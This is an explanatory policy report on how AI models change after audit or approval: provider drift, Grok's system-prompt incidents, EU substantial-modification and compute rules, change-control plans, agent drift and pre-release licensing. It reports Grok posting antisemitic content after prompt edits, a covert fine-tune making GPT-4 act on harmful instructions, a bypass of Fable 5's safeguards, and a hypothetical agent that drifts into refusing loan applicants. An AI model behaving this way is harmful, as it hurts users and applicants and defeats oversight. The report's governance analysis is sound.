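DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts funded founders received would have concluded that the bias fell by more than two-thirds. The bank could make the same mistake if it compared the size of the loans it granted to men and women but ignored whom it refused.

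As Facchini says, it isn't surprising that a new model behaves differently. The study also can't cleanly separate the effect of replacing a model from the effect of time, because only the OpenAI pair was compared on the same day. On that day, the gap in euros was nearly twice as large for gpt-5.6-sol as for gpt-4.1, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the four changes in the elite premium, only DeepSeek's remained significant after correction.

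Short-term instability makes all these comparisons less certain. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name and settings stayed the same. Facchini reran each model only once, so he cannot tell whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation. With gpt-5.6-sol, the premium rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run.

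The premium also varied with the pitch. For every model except gpt-5.6-sol, whose premium was slightly negative for one pitch, the largest premium across the six pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. That is more than gpt-4.1's premium changed in a year. The pitches ran in a fixed order, so some of this variation may be drift within the run, but an audit based on one pitch would probably have given a poor estimate for the others even on the same day.

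The study covers a single task, and only one model was still available under its old name. The 2025 records also do not show which model answered. Facchini identifies gpt-4.1 from the code that sent the requests, because OpenAI's billing history no longer reached back that far. Facchini developed most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, so those results fit the theory but don't test it independently. The requests also contained no system prompt, whereas a real fund or bank would add one, which might increase or reduce the bias. A bank therefore cannot use these figures to predict how much its own system will drift, but they do give it a reason to measure the drift.

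### Who controls the change

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it serves that model, for example with new filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. In product drift, the provider replaces the model, redirects its name to another model or retires it.

Both version drift and product drift occur. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and the company then redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Those are cases of version drift. Product drift occurred on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A customer who missed the changelog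 could have kept using the old name without realising that a different model was answering. Facchini cannot tell which kind of drift affected gpt-4.1, because a model's answers do not show whether its weights or the system around it has changed.

Facchini proposes a theory of evidence anchoring to explain when an audit result stays useful. This depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If a bank runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it decides when that copy changes, and an audit can remain accurate for as long as the bank leaves the system alone. If the provider runs the model, the provider decides when it changes, and an audit may describe a version that is no longer in use, even though a bias common to the whole class is likely to persist across versions.

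This suggests two remedies. Auditors could test a provider's successive models for the shared bias, or providers could keep versions stable, announce changes in advance and identify the exact model in every response. Testing successive models works only for properties they share. Facchini chose a property that was likely to appear in every model, so the study is little help with a flaw found in only one version, which the next might remove or make worse.

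Providers currently promise little. Facchini analysed 43 passages from documentation, policies and terms that were public on 29 October 2026. The passages came from the five model companies and Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek's model.

| Company | Notice promised before retiring a generally available model | What happened in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1, which closes on 14 January 2027 |
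| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that xAI gave customers even less notice, announcing the shutdown of Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models two weeks ahead.

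The promises also have little legal force. They appear in documentation that a company can edit at any time, and none of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or advance warning of changes. Facchini saw only public documents, though, and a large bank might negotiate better terms.

Customers can protect themselves to some extent. Four of the six companies offer fixed versions, and a bank can request one, log which model answered each application and keep the exact prompts it used. Facchini also recommends repeating the audit after any retirement notice or redirect. But only Anthropic promises without restriction that a fixed version will stay the same, and even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

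### Grok's system prompt

System prompts are among the easiest things to edit, and xAI's chatbot Grok shows how much a few sentences can change a model's behaviour. Grok replies publicly to users on X, Elon Musk's social network, so thousands of people can see when something goes wrong.

On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change, which it said had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In February, the company had blamed another employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

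xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but it admitted that someone had got round it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company reversed the change, promised further checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review each edit.

In early July 2025, xAI added a published instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the antisemitic posts and references to Hitler that then followed. xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such edits can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

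xAI traced Grok's behaviour to a set of old instructions rather than the published instruction that had seemed the obvious cause. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July accidentally restored the old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours until xAI disabled the chatbot. Its engineers looked for the harmful lines by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. They blamed three passages: one that described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, one that told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and one that began "Reply to the post just like a human" and called for engaging answers. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to copy the hatred in users' posts instead of refusing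 to respond.

Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the first of these passages and did not find it. xAI was updating the collection by hand, a process he called inadequate. Anyone relying on the collection to monitor Grok would have seen incomplete instructions.

The company that gave this explanation has an interest in describing the episode as a technical accident, and the published instruction may also have contributed. In either case, changes to written instructions produced the behaviour within hours.

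### Can regulators govern the written instructions?

System prompts appeal to regulators because anyone can read them. Before relying on them, a regulator needs to know whether a model reliably follows its prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines this question by reviewing 287 research papers from 2022 to 2025. It classifies each paper's claims about what system-level instructions can achieve as favourable or critical.

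Many papers report that instructions change models' behaviour as intended. In some experiments, stating values explicitly made unsafe answers rarer, and instructions to resist manipulation blocked a significant share of malicious requests. In others, prompts reduced bias, enforced a company's policies or adapted a model to a specialist field.

Other papers found that control fails, often in conditions a real application would meet. Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations and when instructions conflict. Some follow a lower-priority instruction more reliably than the higher-priority one that should override it. Reordering instructions or adding more can make answers less stable, and a prompt that works on one model may not work on another. Several papers also found that models follow values their developers trained into them, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values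 a user specifies.

These findings may be compatible, since the papers tested different models, tasks and instructions. Neumann and colleagues sorted claims instead of combining measurements, so their review can't be used to estimate how often a typical prompt fails. Newer models may well follow instructions better than those in the papers, but Neumann and colleagues argue that this would not remove the basic problem, because a prompt expresses what someone intends and a regulator still needs evidence of what the whole system does.

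They found only eight policy documents that explicitly address such instructions, and examined two approaches closely. The American approach began with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump issued in July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show neutrality by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

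In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies must obtain basic documentation and may ask for more about a model's training, its evaluations, the controls a business customer can add and any changes by third parties. The guidance lists system prompts under all these headings except evaluations. Neumann and colleagues infer that it assumes reading a prompt is enough. This may be slightly harsh, because agencies can separately ask for tests of bias in the outputs. But nothing clearly requires them to test whether the disclosed prompt has the effect it describes.

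The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, it calls for a specification of the model's intended principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. Evaluators receive the specification and can compare it with the model's behaviour, which is more useful than reading the prompt alone. But according to Neumann and colleagues, the Code does not require a log of prompt changes or a new evaluation after an edit, and it does not cover the instructions that customers add. An evaluator could therefore test the bank's model thoroughly without seeing the lending policy that the bank adds to its instructions.

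Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a company writes a prompt that sounds lawful and a regulator accepts it as proof of lawful behaviour. Reading a prompt is a much better way to expose a violation than to establish compliance. If the bank's prompt told the model to refuse everyone from a certain district, a regulator could object without running any tests. An inspector who saw Grok's prompt in May 2025 might also have spotted the political instruction. But few would have predicted that telling Grok to reply like a human would lead it to praise Hitler, and xAI itself had to run experiments to find the connection.

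Disclosing prompts also has drawbacks. Companies keep them secret to protect commercial information and to make attacks harder, since a prompt may contain configuration details that attackers can learn from. Secrecy gives limited protection, though, because researchers extracted hidden prompts from models in many of the reviewed studies. A company could also show its prompts to a regulator without publishing them.

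Prescribing the wording of prompts would not help much either, because a sentence that works on today's model may have little effect on its successor. Neumann and colleagues advise against standard wording unless tests show that it works across different systems. They recommend that companies keep dated versions of their prompts, record the reasons for each change, and test the combined instructions of everyone who contributes to them. The bank would then run a fixed set of loan applications through the complete system before a new lending prompt takes effect, and save the results with the prompt.

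Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has adopted part of this approach. In a trial that uses language models to evaluate procurement applications, it applies change controls to the models, prompts and data so that it can document how it reached each result. If an outside provider hosts the model, these controls will record the agency's own changes but will not stop the provider from changing the model.

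## When does a changed model have to be assessed again?

The Australian agency's change controls record what changed, but they don't determine when a change invalidates an earlier approval. The law has to define which changes require a new assessment. If every edit did, the bank would have to repeat the process to correct a typing error in its system prompt, but if none did, it could win approval for a cautious system and then replace it with a reckless one.

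### The same system or a new one

In the Ship of Theseus, an old philosophical puzzle, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until no original plank is left, and it is unclear whether they still have the same ship. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies the puzzle to an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy has stayed stable, but many of the doctors think it needs a full new assessment.

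For Ferrario, a system stays the same, whatever happens to its parts, if it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper working (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and its level of performance against them. By this test, the triage system is probably a new one because the provider changed the requirements, unless the original documentation allowed for that. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide the levels. If the only levels are pass and fail, a system could get much worse and still count as the same one, while with a hundred levels, a week of retraining would probably make it a new one.

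### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be assessed again after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment is a check, before launch, that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. For a loan system, the provider carries out this check itself. A substantially modified system legally counts as new, but the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, allows providers to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

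In the loan example, the bank would have this duty. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system, while the AI company remains the provider of the model. Anyone else who later makes a substantial modification takes over as the system's provider.

Article 43(4) exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning after launch, if the provider determined the changes at the first assessment and documented them. The bank could state at the outset that it will fine-tune the model every quarter on recent applications, and that the error rate for each group of applicants must stay within certain limits. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment.

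Under such a plan, the provider makes promises about models that do not exist yet. Retraining can produce a somewhat different model each time, so tests of one version may reveal little about the next. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) therefore argues that the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system should describe the training recipe rather than any single version. The bank would then have to train several versions before launch and report how much they differed. For the recipes in the paper, a full audit took only minutes to hours of computing.

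Many ordinary changes are hard to classify. One of Schnurr's examples is a hiring tool that a retailer uses for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to decide on promotions and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the same is true if the retailer extends the tool to every job it advertises, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, as in the bank's case, the answer depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly.

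The Act sets no numerical threshold either. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning reduced the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. The paper presents this drop only as evidence for a legal decision that someone else must make, although most people would call it a large change in a medical adviser.

Companies may respond by choosing whichever kind of change looks smallest. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then claim it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. Some classifications would support this claim. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the researchers Hacker and Holweg class system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but heavier fine-tuning and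 jailbreaking as substantial. The Grok episode is a good reason not to classify changes by technique, since a few lines of text were enough to cause the problem.

Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each lower accuracy for part-time workers by half a percentage point, none may look substantial, but together they cost five points. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. He would otherwise leave routine updates alone, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. (His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule.)

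A periodic check of each system could still miss the effects that one system has on another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its scores, so the second system may work less well even though it hasn't changed.

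None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the rules begin are covered only once their design changes significantly. The delay therefore gives a bank that launches its loan system in early 2027 a reason to leave the design alone, even if a change would improve it.

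### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose against which to judge a change. Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes a model) as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

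For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is

10^25 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A fine-tune of 10^20 operations is about 33,000 times too small to reach the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By that rule, such a fine-tune of a model with 70 billion weights would cover about 240 million tokens, or perhaps 2,000 books. Reaching the threshold would take about 8 trillion tokens.

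A modifier who does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original training took uses a fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For example, if a provider secretly used 6 × 10^26 operations to train a model with systemic risk, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26 for a modifier who knew that figure and sixty times lower for one who did not.

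By contrast, when the original provider changes a model after starting its large pre-training run (the long first stage of training), the Commission still considers it the same model, and no particular amount of further training makes it a new one. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk.

| Change to a model trained with 10^25 operations | Computing, as a share of the original | If an outsider makes it | If the original provider makes it |
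|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | None | Below the threshold | Same model |
| One fine-tune of 10^20 | 0.001% | Below the threshold | Same model |
| 34 fine-tunes of 10^23 each | 34% in total | Unclear whether they add up | Same model |
| Further training of 5 × 10^24 | 50% | Outsider probably becomes a provider | Same model |

The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that it is uncertain how repeated fine-tunes are treated, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. It can also be unclear who made a change. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface, the Commission would decide case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

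A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. It must document what it changed, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

Orrick finds no clear answer to who is responsible for a change below the threshold. The guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, though it may not know about the change because the Act does not require modifiers to report it. Orrick recommends contracts that oblige customers to report modifications and allow the provider to audit them. Such contracts are feasible with a bank that has an account, but much harder with anonymous users of an open-weight model.

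### Does computing power track risk?

The European Commission defends the rule partly on practical grounds. Training compute is fairly easy to estimate, and it usually rises with model size and the amount of data. A modification that uses a third of the original model's compute will therefore probably involve a lot of new data and produce risks that the original provider could not have foreseen. The Commission also wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

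But some changes that use little compute have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques that improve a model after training. Most of the techniques studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. If one such technique used 1 per cent of the original training compute, it could make a model trained with 10^25 operations perform as well as one trained with 5 × 10^25, while using only about 3 per cent of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to act on harmful instructions.

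Other improvements need no training. For example, a model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on the computing a model uses while answering.

The one-third figure is only an indicator. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) notes that the overriding test is still whether generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. In principle, a tiny fine-tune that removed a model's refusal to help with biological weapons could meet that test. But the guidelines would give its developer little help in recognising this, because compute is the only indicator they put a number on. The one-third rule therefore seems a poor way to find dangerous modifications, although it seems reasonable for finding modifiers with the resources to handle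 regulation.

### Options for regulating downstream developers

Williams and colleagues describe three broad options. One is for legislators to regulate downstream developers directly, which would let a regulator step in when a developer makes a model more dangerous. But the rules would then apply to thousands of companies and individuals, some of whom could not afford to comply or would not have enough access to the model to test it properly.

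Legislators could instead require the original developers to guard against what others might do with their models. Developers could screen customers, restrict fine-tuning, monitor for abuse, and leave a margin in their risk assessments for improvements that others might make. Many already do some of this. But a developer might forbid useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods to protect itself. Many of these measures are also impractical once the weights are public.

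The lightest option is to add no new regulation and instead clarify how liability law applies or issue voluntary guidance. Liability law can deal with harms nobody predicted, but it develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, duties on original developers, and monitoring for harm from modified models. If that proves insufficient, they suggest a narrow rule for downstream developers who modify an already regulated model. It would apply to those who knowingly weaken the model's safeguards significantly, or who have other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large jump in ability at dangerous tasks. These developers would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that new safeguards had reduced it.

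This rule would require reassessment of the 10^20 fine-tune for biological weapons but not of the bank's quarterly retraining, a better result than the one-third rule gives. But it depends heavily on what people know and admit. A malicious developer will not register, and a careless one may not realise that ordinary fine-tuning has weakened the safeguards.

### "Substantially modified" in the American laws

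The three American state laws also require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model. California's SB 53 does not define the phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what standard they use.

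This makes some sense, because a developer knows much more than a legislature about which changes affect its model. But it also lets the developer decide which changes count. A company could decide that only a new pre-training run counts, publish that rule and follow it. If a competitor reported every major round of fine-tuning, the public would wrongly infer that the competitor's models changed more often.

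SB 53 does not apply to most downstream modifiers, because it covers only those who train a frontier model themselves. Someone who downloads a frontier model and uses 10^20 operations to remove its safeguards is not a frontier developer. The original developer's report may therefore be the only one, and it may describe safeguards that the modified copy no longer has.

### Approving changes in advance

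Regulators of medical devices and cars have dealt with software updates for years. Both have ways to avoid requiring a full new approval for every update, and neither relies on the amount of computing used.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe a shift among medical regulators from approving a fixed product to controlling changes over its life. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan together with its application to sell the device. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

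- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and the way the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, the manufacturer of software that detects tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one in a test set never used for training. If it does, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The plan does not cover a version that fails the test, or a change that extends the software to heart scans. The FDA advises manufacturers to keep the list of planned changes short and specific enough to test.

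UN Regulation 156, which applies to new cars in the EU and several other markets, focuses on how manufacturers manage software updates. Before a manufacturer can get approval for a vehicle type, an authority must certify the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for recording versions, checking which vehicles an update suits and judging what it will affect. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses each update. If an update affects something the authority approved, such as braking, the manufacturer must have the approval extended or obtain a new one. Otherwise it can release the update and keep a record.

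The regulation also provides for approved software to have an identification number that changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the manufacturer's records to see whether the car has the software that the authority approved. The manufacturer must tell owners about an update before installing it. If a wireless update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or a safe state.

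Like SB 53, Regulation 156 lets the company make the first judgment about whether a change matters. Under Regulation 156, however, an authority has already examined how the company makes that judgment.

Much of this would suit the bank. Its loan system has a defined task, so the bank can list likely changes, set limits on errors and test every version on the same applications. Article 43(4) already allows something close to an FDA plan, but the bank would approve its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews the manufacturer's.

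A change control plan is harder to write for the underlying model. Such a plan compares a new version with an assessed baseline, and Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually lack one because no initial assessment has fixed their purpose. A provider could promise that its next model will read payslips at least as well as the current one, but it couldn't make and test that promise for every task its customers use the model for. The next model may also have abilities that nobody listed. A plan broad enough to cover all these tasks and abilities would in effect let the provider change anything.

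Divided responsibility is another obstacle. The provider and the bank each control only part of the loan system, whereas a car maker is responsible for the whole vehicle and owners rarely rewrite the braking software. With an open-weight model, the original provider cannot even send an update to everyone who has a copy.

The identification number could be applied to models much more easily. If every response included a code that changed whenever the provider altered the weights, filters, system prompt or default settings, the bank would know when to repeat its tests. Google's customers would have noticed at once when the company redirected their requests to another model. The code would not show how much the model's behaviour had changed. It would also cover only the parts of the configuration that the provider controls, but the bank can keep its own record of the rest. The AI Office could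 also examine how providers test and announce updates, much as vehicle authorities examine car makers, without having to approve each update.

### Telling users about smaller changes

An update can stay within every approved limit and still mislead the people who use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity, meaning that an expert user cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. For example, loan officers may have learned over months that the model is too harsh on applicants with several jobs, and corrected for it. If an update removes the harshness and the officers keep correcting for it, they will be too lenient with those applicants.

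Announcing every update would not help much, because busy people would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only changes above a threshold. The provider chooses several measures of how well the system works and records their values at launch. After each update, it calculates how far the values have moved. A simple version adds up the differences:

D = |m₁(now) − m₁(launch)| + |m₂(now) − m₂(launch)| + …

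Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the measures. If D exceeds a chosen limit, the provider tells users about the update. Suppose the bank tracks the error rate, the refusal rate for applicants with several jobs and the share of cases sent to a human. At launch these are 4, 20 and 10 per cent, and after an update they are 3.5, 26 and 9 per cent. D is 0.5 + 6 + 1 = 7.5 percentage points. If the limit were 5, the bank would warn its loan officers, even though the error rate fell.

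Each new version is always compared with the system as it was at launch, so small updates that together exceed the limit still trigger a notice. But once the system has passed the limit, even a trivial update triggers another notice unless someone resets the baseline.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with a system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient or wait. Retraining slightly improves the system's overall performance but also makes it recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients. Under their proposal, a short notice would appear on the screen the doctors already use, with more detail one click away and a full record for auditors. They also imagine that four days after the update, a doctor who doesn't know about it relies on the system, and a patient deteriorates as a result. The provider can show that the system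 stayed within its limits and the hospital that it trained its staff, but nobody can show that the doctor had been told about the update. A notice that the hospital must acknowledge would close that gap.

The proposal is still untested, and its value depends on which measures the provider tracks. If the provider had tracked only overall performance, D would have barely changed and the doctors would not have been alerted. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no general method for choosing the measures or the limit. They propose that the provider document its choices so that reviewers can challenge them later.

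### Agents that change as they work

All these rules assume that someone makes a change at a particular time, but an agent can change without anyone updating it. Suppose the bank's agent saves a note after each application, and after several thousand cases the notes suggest that applicants with several jobs rarely send missing documents. The agent starts refusing these applicants without asking for the documents, though its weights and system prompt are the same as on the day of the assessment.

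*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this runtime behavioural drift. The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment, so drift is not unlawful in itself. But it is hard to tell adaptation that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification. The bank could have planned for the agent to learn from its notes, but to rely on the exemption in Article 43(4) it would also have to show that the results stayed within the limits it set.

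Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced do not currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Some agents with a memory could still meet them. The bank could save dated copies of the agent's notes, run the same test applications through the agent every week and return to an earlier copy if the refusals shifted. It could also clear the notes after each case, but the agent would then lose anything useful it had learned. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

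An agent's purpose can also drift. A bank might give its staff a general office assistant not intended for lending, and the assistant might start ranking loan applicants when told to clear a backlog. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. But Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system when it changes the system's intended purpose, and in this example nobody has decided to change it. Schnurr, writing after the draft appeared, still found it unclear whether the assistant's provider or the bank would be responsible.

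## How can law limit what a model is permitted to do?

The office assistant could rank loan applications only because somebody had given it access to them. If the bank had withheld that access, nobody would need to work out when the assistant's purpose changed. The law can require permission before a provider releases a model, before a customer uses it, or before the model takes an action. These permissions are independent, so a provider may be allowed to sell a model that a particular customer may not use, and a bank may be allowed to use a model for lending but not to let it pay out money.

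### Approval before release

In most countries, a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, examines whether foundation models could have a similar system. It focuses on how the FDA regulates its riskiest class of medical devices. The developer agrees a test protocol with the FDA, then must pass a series of "approval gates" by showing that the device is safe and effective. One gate comes before the device is tried on people and another before it is sold. The FDA can inspect the developer's data and processes at will, and the developer must report failures after the device goes on sale.

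The burden of proof matters most here. Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote the report, told Hendrix (2023) in *An FDA for AI?* that the UK's AI Safety Institute had secured early access to models but had to find any dangers itself. Under an approval system, the developer has to show that the model is safe. When a model is opaque, the burden of proof often decides the outcome, because nobody may have been able to show that the model is either dangerous or safe.

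The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends requiring one approval for the model and, in high-risk areas, another for the application. In the loan example, the provider would need a central AI regulator's approval for its model, and the bank might need a financial regulator's approval to use it for lending.

The Institute acknowledges a weakness in the analogy with medicine. The FDA assesses a device for a narrow purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. An approval process for models would probably test for a few named dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave other risks to rules for applications and to monitoring after release.

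Critics also worry about delay. An early draft of a US executive order on AI testing provided for reviews of up to 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes as longer than a product cycle. With reviews that long, customers might always be using a superseded model. Dunlop answers that a slower rollout, with early access for researchers, is better than testing on the general public, because a release that goes wrong is very hard to reverse. A regulator could limit the delay by reviewing only the most capable models.

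Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This is a real risk for AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests compulsory industry fees, a budget for independent evaluators and a formal role for affected people, much as patient representatives take part in FDA approvals. The James Madison Institute fears the opposite, that if a company can't earn revenue from a model until the White House approves it, an administration can demand concessions in return, including over what the model may output. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would help against both problems.

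Approval could also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford it. Merlin Stein, the report's other author, cited an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit, that complying with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk costs less than 2 per cent, presumably of the model's development cost. He accepted that FDA-style approval would be more demanding. Dunlop added that training runs costing potentially hundreds of millions of dollars may already push the industry towards a few large companies, and that the European Medicines Agency has an office that helps smaller firms and can reduce their fees. Large companies can also benefit from knowing the rules before anyone else does, which these replies don't address.

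### The American framework

The United States has chosen a formally voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

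The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licence without statutory authority, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt. But the government has other powers. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. It used export controls to do this, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this should not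 "become the long-term default".

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary in name only. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly told Yicai that once the White House considers a model a security risk, its developer cannot realistically refuse. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive, because any workable compulsory system would need a government test for dangerous capabilities.

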